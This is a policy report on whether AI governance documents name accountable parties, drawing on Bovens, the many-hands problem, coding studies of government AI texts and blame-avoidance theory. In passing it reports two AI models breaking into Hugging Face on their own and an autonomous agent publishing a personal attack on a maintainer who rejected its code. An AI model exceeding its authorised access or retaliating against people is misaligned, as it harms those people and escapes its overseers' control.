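# Why Public AI Governance Documents Avoid Assigning Accountability, and What That Predicts for Enforcement

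## What it means to hold someone accountable

Governance documents are the strategies, guidance, codes, bills and laws in which governments set out how they will promote, use and control artificial intelligence (AI). One argument is that officials write a great deal in them about security but little about who must answer when something goes wrong, that they do this mainly to avoid blame, and that weak enforcement will follow. Testing this argument requires a fixed definition of accountability, because people use the word for several things that can exist independently.

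Much of the research on AI takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's study of the European Union. Bovens wanted to test critics' claim that EU institutions lacked accountability, but found that the word had become too vague to use. He defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor, the accountable party, and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person, a company or a public body, and the forum is usually a regulator, a court or a parliament.

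These steps have counterparts in current AI regulation. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of large AI models, acted as a forum asking questions when it sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can also impose consequences, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

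Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens argues that without possible consequences an actor is merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who often cannot punish anyone, may still be very effective at getting a wrong put right. The dispute matters for AI because some safety reporting is voluntary. A company that publishes a safety report and takes questions about it has given an account of itself under the looser definition, but Bovens also requires that the company be obliged to do so and face possible consequences. The rest of this report uses Bovens's definition, which is more demanding, so more documents will fall short of it.

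### Responsibility, liability, transparency and blame

Official texts often use "accountability" more loosely. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, an AI principle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it as an expectation that organisations will make their AI systems function properly and show that they have done so. This definition does not require a forum. The principle uses "liability" to refer to adverse legal consequences, while "responsibility" can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome.

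A person can be accountable in one sense but not in others. In a hypothetical case, a volunteer agrees to maintain the safety filter in a free, open-source model. He is responsible for a task, but nobody can demand an explanation from him, he owes no damages, he publishes nothing about the work and nobody blames him.

Liability can also exist on its own. Suppose a law makes the owner of a delivery robot pay a fixed sum for every collision, regardless of who was at fault. A claims office handles the payments, keeps its files confidential, and may not ask for reasons. An owner whose contractor runs the robot must pay but doesn't have to do anything else.

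Transparency and blame can each exist without accountability. A start-up might post every test result, including failures, for a model it built as an exercise and never released. Blame can fall on a famous researcher who is abused online over a chatbot's bad advice, even though she never worked on the chatbot and no court or regulator has any reason to call her to answer for it.

Accountability can also exist without the other four. Suppose a minister appears before a closed parliamentary committee to explain a translation error by an AI system that a predecessor bought. The committee can question the minister and call for a resignation, but it accepts the explanation. The minister has been fully accountable, despite never having had the task, owing no money, telling the public nothing and receiving no blame.

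In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Gao Ya (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The post made the break-in public, but it was not an answer to a body entitled to ask further questions.

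### The problem of many hands

A forum has to know whom to call before it can question anyone. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson named the difficulty with this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the result to any one of them.

AI products raise the same problem across several organisations. In another invented case, a developer releases a model and notes, deep in the documentation, that its answers on medicine get worse in long conversations. A pharmacy chain builds the model into a customer assistant and, to save money, drops the pharmacist who would have checked its answers. An outside firm had tested the model, but its contract covered only short conversations. A government AI institute with no power to stop the release read the firm's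 summary and published a favourable assessment. Forty messages into a chat, the assistant tells a customer to double a dose, and the customer ends up in hospital.

Each of the four has a true defence. The developer gave a warning, the chain relied on a public assessment, the tester did what the contract asked, and the institute could not have blocked anything. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which engineers and firms tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may keep knowledge of a risk to itself for reasons of commercial confidentiality, or that the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products interact.

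In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) distinguished contributing to an outcome from having to answer for it, and argued that the two should match. In the pharmacy case, there are four contributors, but so far nobody has to answer for the outcome.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can decide whom to hold accountable inside a large organisation. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by what they did. These work less well across four organisations. Treating each as a single actor still leaves four actors, and the developer, the chain, the tester and the institute have no common superior. Holding all four answerable for everything ignores differences in guilt, an objection Bovens himself raises. Judging each by its contribution requires an investigator with access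 to all of their files. In practice, somebody outside the four organisations, usually a legislature, has to decide in advance who is accountable.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that a legislature may designate a party that did not directly cause the harm, choosing it for its money, its ability to explain or its position in a hierarchy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* takes the opposing view that where many actors contribute, pinning the whole outcome on one of them makes poor legal sense. It proposes keeping the regulated user of the system mainly responsible and giving others a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The pharmacy chain would answer first, and the developer would answer for what it knew. This is fairer, but it gives each party a reason to argue about its share.

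Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, doubt that the problem can always be solved. They studied an incident with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, built on the open-source software OpenClaw. After a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected the agent's code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For over a week nobody could identify the person operating it. An agent cannot go to prison or learn from a punishment, so during that week no one could be called to account. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful. They attribute such barriers to the way firms produce and install software, not to the nature of software. The two positions are close, since Nguyen and colleagues hold that accountability is unattainable only under the current arrangement of people, systems and institutions. A law requiring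 every agent to have a registered operator would change that arrangement.

### General-purpose models and frontier AI

Many of the duties at issue depend on the kind of model a company makes. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The definition, which appears in full on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used in training, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

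Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company cannot easily tell whether a phrase like "most capable" covers its product, so legislators often use the computing power used in training as a stand-in. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and so carries extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall in the EU's stricter tier but outside California's definition.

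Whoever sets a numerical threshold also decides who owes the duty, and fixed thresholds become outdated. The EU threshold reflects the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were about to pass it.

### What each kind of document can assign

A strategy states a government's aims. A cabinet can use one to give its own departments tasks and dates, and to name the minister who will report to parliament on them, but it cannot use one to place a legal duty on a company. A strategy's lack of penalties for negligent developers therefore proves little about whether the government is avoiding accountability. It is more telling if the strategy doesn't say which minister answers for the government's own promises.

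Guidance explains how an authority interprets existing rules. The Commission says its guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but it will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, for example, a company that modifies another firm's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Most companies that adapt a model stay below that threshold, so those obligations remain with the original maker.

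A code of practice lists measures that companies agree to take. It can spell out what an accountable party must do, but the penalty has to come from elsewhere. When experts were drafting the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* placed fines, sanctions and liability outside the code's scope. Signing the code still has some legal effect, because the AI Office may take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

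A bill shows what accountability its sponsors want to assign, but it assigns none until it becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models. SB 53, which became law the following year, is much narrower, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Only binding law, meaning rules in effect that a court or regulator can enforce, can supply every element of accountability for a private company. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Breaches of the act carry a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. But not every provision of the act is binding. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report such incidents with models below the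 frontier.

### The accountability test

The accountability test consists of five questions about a text: who owes the duty, to whom, what triggers it, by when, and what follows a breach. These are close to the four questions that Cooper and colleagues draw from Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The test adds a deadline because, without one, a forum can hardly tell when a delay has become a breach.

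This invented sentence passes: "The provider of a frontier model must report any serious injury involving the model to the AI Regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, and the Regulator may fine a provider up to 2% of its annual turnover for failing to report." This one, also invented, fails: "Developers should ensure that advanced AI systems are safe throughout their life cycle."

| Question | Sentence that passes | Sentence that fails |
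|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The provider of the model | "Developers", which could mean several firms |
| To whom? | The AI Regulator | No answer |
| What triggers it? | Learning of a serious injury | No answer |
| By when? | Within 72 hours | No answer |
| What follows a breach? | A fine of up to 2% of turnover | No answer |

In the pharmacy case, the second sentence would let the model's maker and the pharmacy chain each claim that the other was the developer in question. Adding the word "accountable" to such a sentence does not fix it. The OECD principle contains the phrase "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", but it also lacks a forum, a deadline and a consequence.

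The first sentence passes the test, but it makes the provider answer only for keeping quiet about an injury, not for the injury itself. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "nominal responsibility", where the person designated on paper has no authority to intervene. The test would miss this because it measures wording rather than power.

A government can assign a task to a body without making anyone accountable for it. Suppose a strategy contains the line "The National AI Institute will test frontier models before release." Under this line, the institute has a task, but nobody has a duty to explain why if it tests nothing. A second sentence could make the director accountable for the same task: "The institute's director must explain any untested release to the parliamentary science committee within 30 days, and the committee may recommend the director's dismissal."

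Thompson found this kind of gap in the 9/11 Commission's report. The commissioners wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. In some recommendations they gave definite duties to particular officials, but often they did not specify who should carry out a reform.

### Four premises

The argument about AI governance documents rests on four premises, all of them still to be tested.

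1. Governments seldom name the accountable party in their AI governance documents. Showing this means putting the accountability test to actual documents and judging each one against what a document of its kind could have contained.

2. Officials gain by not naming anyone. Blame avoidance is conduct by officeholders meant to reduce the blame they may receive for bad outcomes, and the claim is that vague wording serves this purpose before anything has gone wrong.

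3. That motive explains the silence better than other causes do. There are rivals. The drafters of a strategy may lack the legal power to bind a company, or may not know which of many hands to pick. A wish for agreement can have the same effect: a co-chair of the 11 September commission said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

4. Gaps in a text carry over into enforcement. If this is right, regulators will act late, rarely or not at all where a document lacks an accountable party, a forum or a consequence. It would be wrong if regulators managed to hold companies to account under loosely worded texts, or if they left precise ones unused.

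## What AI documents say about security and about who answers

Four research teams have categorized the contents of more than 800 government texts on AI, and twelve national audit offices have compared how their governments plan for the technology. They recorded related features, such as how much detail a document gives on a risk or whether a duty is legally binding, but none counted accountable parties directly. These figures can be used to test the premise that governments seldom name who is accountable, but each needs some interpretation first.

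### Security in US federal documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, scored 684 US federal documents on how they treat 24 kinds of risk and 14 sectors of the economy. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include proposals as well as laws and executive orders. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific measures. A score of 3, which the researchers call "good coverage", requires explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

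| Risk or sector | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 (39%) | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 | 27% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 | 5% |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 | 5% |
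| National security (a sector) | 415 (61%) | 282 | 68% |
| Finance and insurance (a sector) | 93 (14%) | 36 | 39% |

Almost half of the documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, which can let an attacker break in, steal data or make a system misbehave. No other risk comes up as often. But 259 of those 332 documents mention security only briefly, and none of the 24 risks gets good coverage in more than half of the documents that mention it.

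The contrast with accountability is also weaker than it first looks. One risk on the list is a lack of transparency, which the researchers define partly by how hard it becomes to hold people accountable for harm. Half as many documents mention it as mention system security, but 72 give it good coverage, compared with 73 for security. Governance failure, the risk that rules and oversight don't keep up with AI, gets good coverage in 107. More documents mention security than either of these risks only because more mention it in passing.

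The study treats national security as a sector, like finance or health care, not as a risk. A bill on how the Pentagon buys software for scheduling aircraft repairs would count as a national security document even if it didn't mention hackers. Adding the 61% of documents that mention national security to the 49% that mention system security would therefore overstate how much the government writes about securing AI, and would count many documents twice.

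A bill can also cover security well without making anyone accountable. A bill with a page on encrypting a model, logging who uses it and checking for intruders every quarter would score a 3 even if nobody had to answer for a theft. A bill with one sentence requiring the Secretary of Commerce to explain any theft of a federal model to Congress within seven days might score only a 2, although it answers four of the five questions in the accountability test and lacks only a consequence for a breach.

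Hung and colleagues do describe some documents that fit the premise, calling on several departments to coordinate on cybersecurity but giving none of them a particular responsibility. The researchers offer these as examples but don't report how many there are.

The results have other limitations. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the documents, and the team chose it after comparing several models with human reviewers on just six documents. The analysis gives a narrow bill as much weight as a major executive order. The collection also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, which matters most in heavily regulated industries. In a survey of 272 experts, finance received the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, yet few of the documents mention finance. Banks already answer to regulators under older laws, so the gap may be smaller than it seems.

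### What twenty other jurisdictions require

A second study, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the premise because it records who bears each duty and what follows a breach. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. None of the 20 hosts a developer of the most capable models. The study leaves out the US and China, and everything on defence and national security. In 101 documents from before August 2026, it found 382 provisions, each roughly a section of a document, on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and reporting incidents.

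Security doesn't dominate here. Among the provisions on assessing risks, 21 name cyber risks and 21 name risks to fundamental rights.

Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of these, and about half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The UK has 44 provisions in total, more than almost any other jurisdiction, but only 12 are binding. Those 12 are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none of the 12 puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

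The 22% figure can be misleading for two reasons. The other 78% includes strategies, guidance and bills, which cannot bind companies, so a government that publishes a lot of advice lowers its percentage without weakening any law. Also, some documents that aren't law have much the same effect. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In Japan, according to an expert interviewed by the researchers, companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". These companies are accountable to a regulator, but the threat of punishment comes from its other powers, not from the AI guidance.

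Even binding texts can be unclear about who owes a duty. Fifteen of the 20 binding documents don't define general-purpose AI or anything like it. Of the 52 definitions in the whole collection, half describe a model, which points to its developer, but eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". If a law tells those responsible for "AI technology" to prevent harm, a developer and a hospital that uses its model can each argue that the duty is the other's.

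#### Companies that check themselves

Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment, in which an organisation tests its own model or its own use of a model. Thirty allow an independent tester, and some let the organisation choose.

Self-assessment can be compatible with accountability. Taxpayers work out their own tax, but they must send in a return, and the tax office can check it and fine them. Most AI provisions lack these reporting and enforcement steps. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority. A developer could find that its model helps people make weapons, record this as instructed and never share the report.

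Most evaluation provisions also specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law on AI, although the study's summary omits the Korean one.

#### Prohibitions that nobody has to watch

The study includes 127 prohibitions, and 56% contain nothing about who would notice a breach. Of those that do mention detection, over half leave it to the organisation subject to the prohibition. Only 14%, or about eight of the 127, name somebody else, such as the police or a certification body.

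This silence is less serious than it sounds. It is most common among absolute bans (27 of 39), which Schwab and colleagues note are typically in criminal laws and ethics charters. A law against using AI to make sexual images of children doesn't need to specify who will detect violations, because victims can complain and the police investigate crimes anyway. The silence matters more when a company can break a rule in private. If a law forbids training a model to deceive its operators, only the company's own staff are likely to see a breach.

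### Duties that governments give themselves

In these documents, 46% of the provisions on risk assessment place the duty on a public authority. The UK has ten of these, about a third. This counts against a simple version of the premise, that governments avoid naming anyone at all.

But many of these duties are light, such as keeping a register of risks, setting up a coordination centre and monitoring the market. None of them applies specifically before a model's release. A duty to keep a risk register doesn't by itself make a department answer for a register that misses an obvious danger.

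Most bodies that evaluate models have a similar weakness. Eleven of the jurisdictions have such a body, often called an AI safety institute, but only the EU's AI Office can make companies act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests models that companies choose to submit. If it found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, it could tell the company or publish the finding, but it couldn't make the company fix the model or delay its release.

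This isn't because the countries lack bodies with enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues listed 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, and 48% of them, mostly older institutions, can enforce rules. Of the 31 bodies governments set up specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. A financial regulator can punish a bank for using a model carelessly but usually has no power over the company that made the model, and the institutes that understand models best can't punish anyone.

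### Reporting serious incidents

The accountability test applies well to rules on reporting incidents because Schwab and colleagues divided those rules into almost the same parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if no report arrives. They found only 27 incident-reporting provisions. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, have none.

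Six of the 27 set a deadline in hours or days, while many of the rest use phrases like "promptly" or "without undue delay". Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

Nine of the provisions are about the companies that provide AI. Three of these are binding and in force, all in the EU. No provider elsewhere in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident. This finding doesn't extend to the US, where California's SB 53 imposes such a duty.

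Some countries route AI incident reports through systems they built for other purposes. South Korea's financial guidelines, for example, call for banks and other financial firms to report serious AI incidents to their supervisor immediately, but set no penalty for failing to do so. Systems like this can miss harms outside their original purpose. If a chatbot persuades a dozen people to stop taking their heart medication, a system built for data theft, service outages and suspicious transactions may not require a report.

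Sometimes a document leaves out consequences on purpose. India's 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents and keep penalties out of it so that organisations will be more willing to report. The guidelines therefore fail the last question of the test. This approach may well produce more reports, but a company faces no penalty for staying silent.

The Brazilian resolution meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability, because a court has to report to another public body by a fixed time and may have to take corrective action. Schwab and colleagues rightly doubt that a report from one part of the state to another creates any accountability outside government, but Bovens's definition doesn't require an outsider. The courts' accountability is more complete than most of what the sampled documents require of AI companies.

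The study has limits. AI tools helped extract many of the provisions, although outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers picked the twenty jurisdictions instead of drawing them at random, and they based their categories partly on EU law, which makes it easier for the EU to score well. They recorded what the texts require, not whether companies comply or regulators act.

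### Who answers inside public bodies

Documents on governments' own use of AI are better at setting out who answers for it. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analysed 37 UK and EU documents that were current in October 2026. All 19 UK documents and 17 of the 18 EU ones contain at least one passage on who answers for AI and to whom. In the UK documents, the public body that uses an AI tool is responsible for its outputs, even if it bought the tool from a company. In the EU documents, the user is responsible for how it uses the tool, and the provider is responsible for whether the tool meets the legal requirements.

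This is evidence against the premise, but the way Yorke chose the documents weakens that evidence. Yorke included only documents that set expectations about checking AI outputs, or about recording or disclosing the use of AI. That excluded documents with no such expectations, which are the ones the premise is mainly about.

The British government publishes records of the algorithms that public bodies use, and these are meant to name an accountable role instead of an individual. For most purposes a role is enough and may even be better, although leaving out the name might look evasive. A parliamentary committee can use the title "Director of Digital Services" to find the right office after the official who held the post has retired, whereas with only that official's name it would have to find out who took over.

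The UK documents seldom specify the consequences when an AI tool fails a check. However, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions can face disciplinary action for breaking its AI security policy, and a public body that discriminates may face legal action under equality law. The EU's AI Act provides for fines, but each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

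A public body can also be clearly responsible and still choose the standard for its own work. Yorke had the AI model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions. Yorke then applied one rule to all eight: send an answer to a human reviewer if the model's score for it is below 0.99. Depending on the version, the rule flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41% of the answers. A department could truthfully tell Parliament that people review its uncertain cases, whether they see nine answers in a thousand or 410. (Some of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, which don't always reflect the model's confidence in its final answer.)

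### What national auditors found

The strongest evidence against the premise that these documents avoid assigning accountability comes from government auditors. Twelve national audit offices carried out the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) through EUROSAI, their European association. It covers countries including France, Italy, Poland, Switzerland and Israel. In 90% of the countries that answered the question, the government had given a specific authority overall responsibility for carrying out its AI strategy in the public sector. Every country that answered also had a body in charge of developing and implementing rules on AI, although only half had published any guidelines.

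So governments usually do name a leader for their AI strategies. Israel's experience shows why this may not be enough. A government resolution had given the Ministry of Innovation the job of leading on AI, and the ministry drew up a national AI programme in 2022. After a new government took office in January 2023, the ministry stopped leading on AI. When the State Comptroller investigated in 2023 and 2024, no body was responsible overall for leading a national programme, pooling the budgets or supervising progress. The government had committed only 40% of the money for the first phase, and 11% of the part meant for a supercomputer.

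Israel had named a lead ministry, but nothing in its AI programme required the ministry to explain itself when it stopped leading. Instead, the Comptroller examined the ministries involved and published a critical report. Because the Comptroller already existed, the programme didn't need to create its own oversight body. A review of Israel's AI documents alone would have missed this oversight, just as a study of AI-specific texts misses general law.

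To strengthen central leadership, the French auditors recommended that France set up a general secretariat by the end of 2025 to oversee AI policy across ministries. They addressed the recommendation to the prime minister, two ministries and a national research institute. The deadline is clear, but each of the four can blame the others if the secretariat is never set up.

The auditors also reported that 75% of the countries that answered have guidelines on problems like bias and privacy in government AI, but only 22% require developers to audit a system for bias before it goes into use. Each figure is based on eight or nine countries and often on governments' own answers, so small differences between the figures mean little.

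### Putting three strategies to the test

AI strategies have long been mainly about spending. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) counted 1,829 measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU. Public investment was the most common type, with 816 measures, compared with 158 for laws and other direct regulation.

The researchers also found that 400 of the measures, or 22%, referred to responsible governance. By "public responsibility" they meant that a government manages AI's effects on society, for example by protecting rights, consulting the public or using AI for a good cause. A Chinese plan for early warnings about pollution counts, but the researchers didn't examine whether anyone must answer if the warnings fail.

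The accountability test also works on more recent strategies if it is limited to what a strategy can give a public body: a task, a deadline and someone to report to.

**The United States.** *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, names lead agencies for many of its actions. It makes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, the lead for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that make them. But the action has no deadline, no rule about which models the centre must test, and no requirement that the centre explain a delay to anyone. The president could have told it to report to the White House every six months. Companies also have no duty to hand over a model.

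The plan is firmer on synthetic DNA. It recommends requiring federally funded research institutions to use suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement in place of voluntary promises. A strategy can evidently specify who must comply and call for consequences, but here the duty falls on laboratories, not AI developers.

**The United Kingdom.** Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for the government in January 2025. One of its 50 recommendations would require all regulators to publish each year how they have enabled innovation and growth through AI. This does fairly well on the test because it identifies who must report and how often, though not what happens to a regulator that doesn't. The plan has no matching recommendation for a yearly report on harm from AI. Under the plan alone, a medical regulator would have to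 account for approving too few AI tools but not for approving a dangerous one, though other laws may require that.

**The European Union.** In its 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission commits to funding an EU capacity for evaluating AI by 2027, as Schwab and colleagues report. The commitment specifies who must act and by when, which is more than the American commitment on evaluation does. If the Commission misses that date, members of the European Parliament can question it under their ordinary powers. The commitment places no duty on AI companies, though the EU's AI Act does.

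These are selected commitments from three strategies, so they can't show what is typical, but they fit the auditors' finding that governments are fairly willing to say who will lead.

### The version of the premise that survives

The first premise is too broad. Governments regularly name the body that will carry out a strategy, and British and EU documents on the public sector usually make clear who is responsible for an AI tool. The claim about security is also too broad. US federal documents mention security more than any other risk, but mostly in passing, and the international study found no similar emphasis.

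A narrower premise is well supported. Outside the EU and a few other places, governments seldom require the developer of a general-purpose model to answer to a body that can act on what it learns. When they give a task to a public body, they often don't say what happens if it neglects the task. The documents often name whoever does the work, and the parts they leave out are usually the forum and the consequence.

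The evidence is strongest for the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. For US federal documents, it consists of a few examples and one strategy, because nobody has yet applied all five questions to a large sample. Even the narrower premise describes only what the texts contain and does not explain why officials left these parts out.

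## How avoiding blame could produce these documents

Officials might leave out the forum and the consequence because clear rules earn them little thanks, while a visible failure can end their careers. The American political scientist Kent Weaver laid the groundwork for this explanation in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), which argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. If a government cuts everyone's taxes by £100 one year and raises them by £100 the next, people pay what they paid before, but many will be angrier.

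Weaver's later essay, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), distinguishes people's tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain from their tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good. Both tendencies could matter for AI. A safety rule that works gives journalists nothing to report, but an AI system that sends ambulances to the wrong addresses for a night will lead the news.

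According to Weaver, politicians respond by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing the buck and joining whichever side is popular. They even give up powers that could have earned them credit. For example, several European countries have tied pensions to life expectancy by a formula, so cuts happen automatically years later and politicians keep "clean hands".

Weaver gives the example of a commission that President George W. Bush appointed in 2001 to study Social Security, the US public pension system. Its report offered several options instead of one recommendation. A single proposal would have given opponents a target and might have hurt Republican candidates in the 2002 elections. According to the argument about AI documents, officials likewise keep a text vague because specific wording would attract blame.

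### Three families of strategy

In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood sorts the ways officials avoid blame into three types: presentation, delegation (which he calls "agency" strategies) and policy design. Each would show up differently in an AI governance document.

| Family | What officials do | Possible trace in an AI document |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Influence how people see a problem and who caused it | Pages on national leadership in AI, and none on the government's own failed projects |
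| Delegation | Decide who formally holds a responsibility | An expert panel, an outside contractor or six "coordinating" ministries |
| Policy design | Choose rules and routines that expose them less | Voluntary commitments, no deadlines, or duties that start after the next election |

Hood counts changing the subject and keeping a low profile as forms of presentation, along with spin. A government can keep a low profile by publishing nothing, and a study of published documents would miss that strategy.

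Policy design can also push officials towards precise rules, because a strict protocol protects the person who follows it. Suppose a hospital regulator must approve any AI tool that passes 14 listed tests. If an approved tool later misses tumours, the regulator can truthfully say that it ran all 14. Weaver's pension formulas work in the same way, since nobody has to take the unpopular decision. So blame avoidance may be the motive for a detailed text as well as a vague one.

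### Before and after an incident

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, distinguished what officials do before anything has gone wrong from what they do afterwards. Reactive blame avoidance happens in public, as when a minister under attack makes excuses, launches an inquiry or demotes a subordinate. Anticipatory blame avoidance is mostly out of sight, in how officials design policies and assign responsibilities. If blame avoidance influences the wording of AI documents, it is mainly the anticipatory kind.

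Anticipatory blame avoidance has two aims. One is to lower the chance that an event attracts blame. Politicians can settle a sensitive matter behind closed doors, as Swiss governments have increasingly done with international agreements because economic integration with the EU is contentious at home. Leaving a date out of an AI strategy has a similar effect. If the government never promised to test medical chatbots by March, nobody can say in April that it missed the deadline.

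The other aim is to prepare ways to shift or spread the blame if the event becomes a scandal anyway. Officials who decide whether to release dangerous prisoners early often rely on expert commissions, which they can blame if a prisoner reoffends. They can also share a decision among as many policymakers as possible, so that each gets less of the blame. If an AI strategy asks six ministries to coordinate, each minister can blame the other five.

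The two aims reinforce each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI failure has a 50% chance of becoming a public controversy, and a controversy has a 40% chance of leading to the minister's dismissal. Her overall risk of dismissal after a failure is 20%. If cautious wording cuts the chance of a controversy to 30%, and a convenient commission cuts the chance that a controversy leads to her dismissal to 20%, her overall risk falls to 6%.

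Officials have to make these preparations early because, as Hinterleitner and Sager point out, new arrangements lack credibility if officials rush them into place once the blaming has started. If a minister announced the day after a disaster that an outside board had been in charge all along, the claim would be hard to believe.

They also explain why wording could matter so much. Blame requires a perceived harm and someone who seems responsible for it. A strategy can make responsibility for a wrongly cancelled operation hard to trace, even though it can't make the cancellation look harmless. Complex arrangements with many participants make this easier, and AI projects often have them already.

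But anticipatory blame avoidance has a drawback, because an official who hides or delegates a decision can't easily take credit if it goes well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect more of it in fields where crises are common and emotions run high. Officials also need to foresee which events will bring blame and have the authority to rearrange responsibilities. A junior drafter who can't foresee what next year's models will do, and can't give orders to another ministry, has little scope for it.

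### Shifting blame and obscuring it

Blame shifting moves blame to another identifiable party, while blame obfuscation makes it hard to tell who is to blame. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether governments achieve these effects by handing tasks to others. The researchers expected an agent that governments don't control, such as a central bank, to draw blame away from them, and an agent outside the government apparatus, such as a private firm or a foreign state, to reduce total blame because journalists and opposition parties pay less attention to outsiders.

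The researchers studied the *Guardian* and newspapers from Germany, France and Austria. In 348 articles, they found 424 statements that held somebody responsible for one of two disputed EU policies. For each policy, they compared the year after one delegation with the year after a later one.

| Policy and agent | Blaming statements | Aimed at member states | Aimed at the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
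| Bailouts, through funds that governments controlled | 112 | 62% | European Central Bank 8% |
| Bailouts, with the independent European Central Bank in a larger role | 89 | 34% | European Central Bank 43% |
| Border control, through the EU agency Frontex | 164 | 38% | Frontex 60%, Libya 1% |
| Border control, with the Libyan coast guard in a larger role | 59 | 31% | Frontex 39%, Libya 31% |

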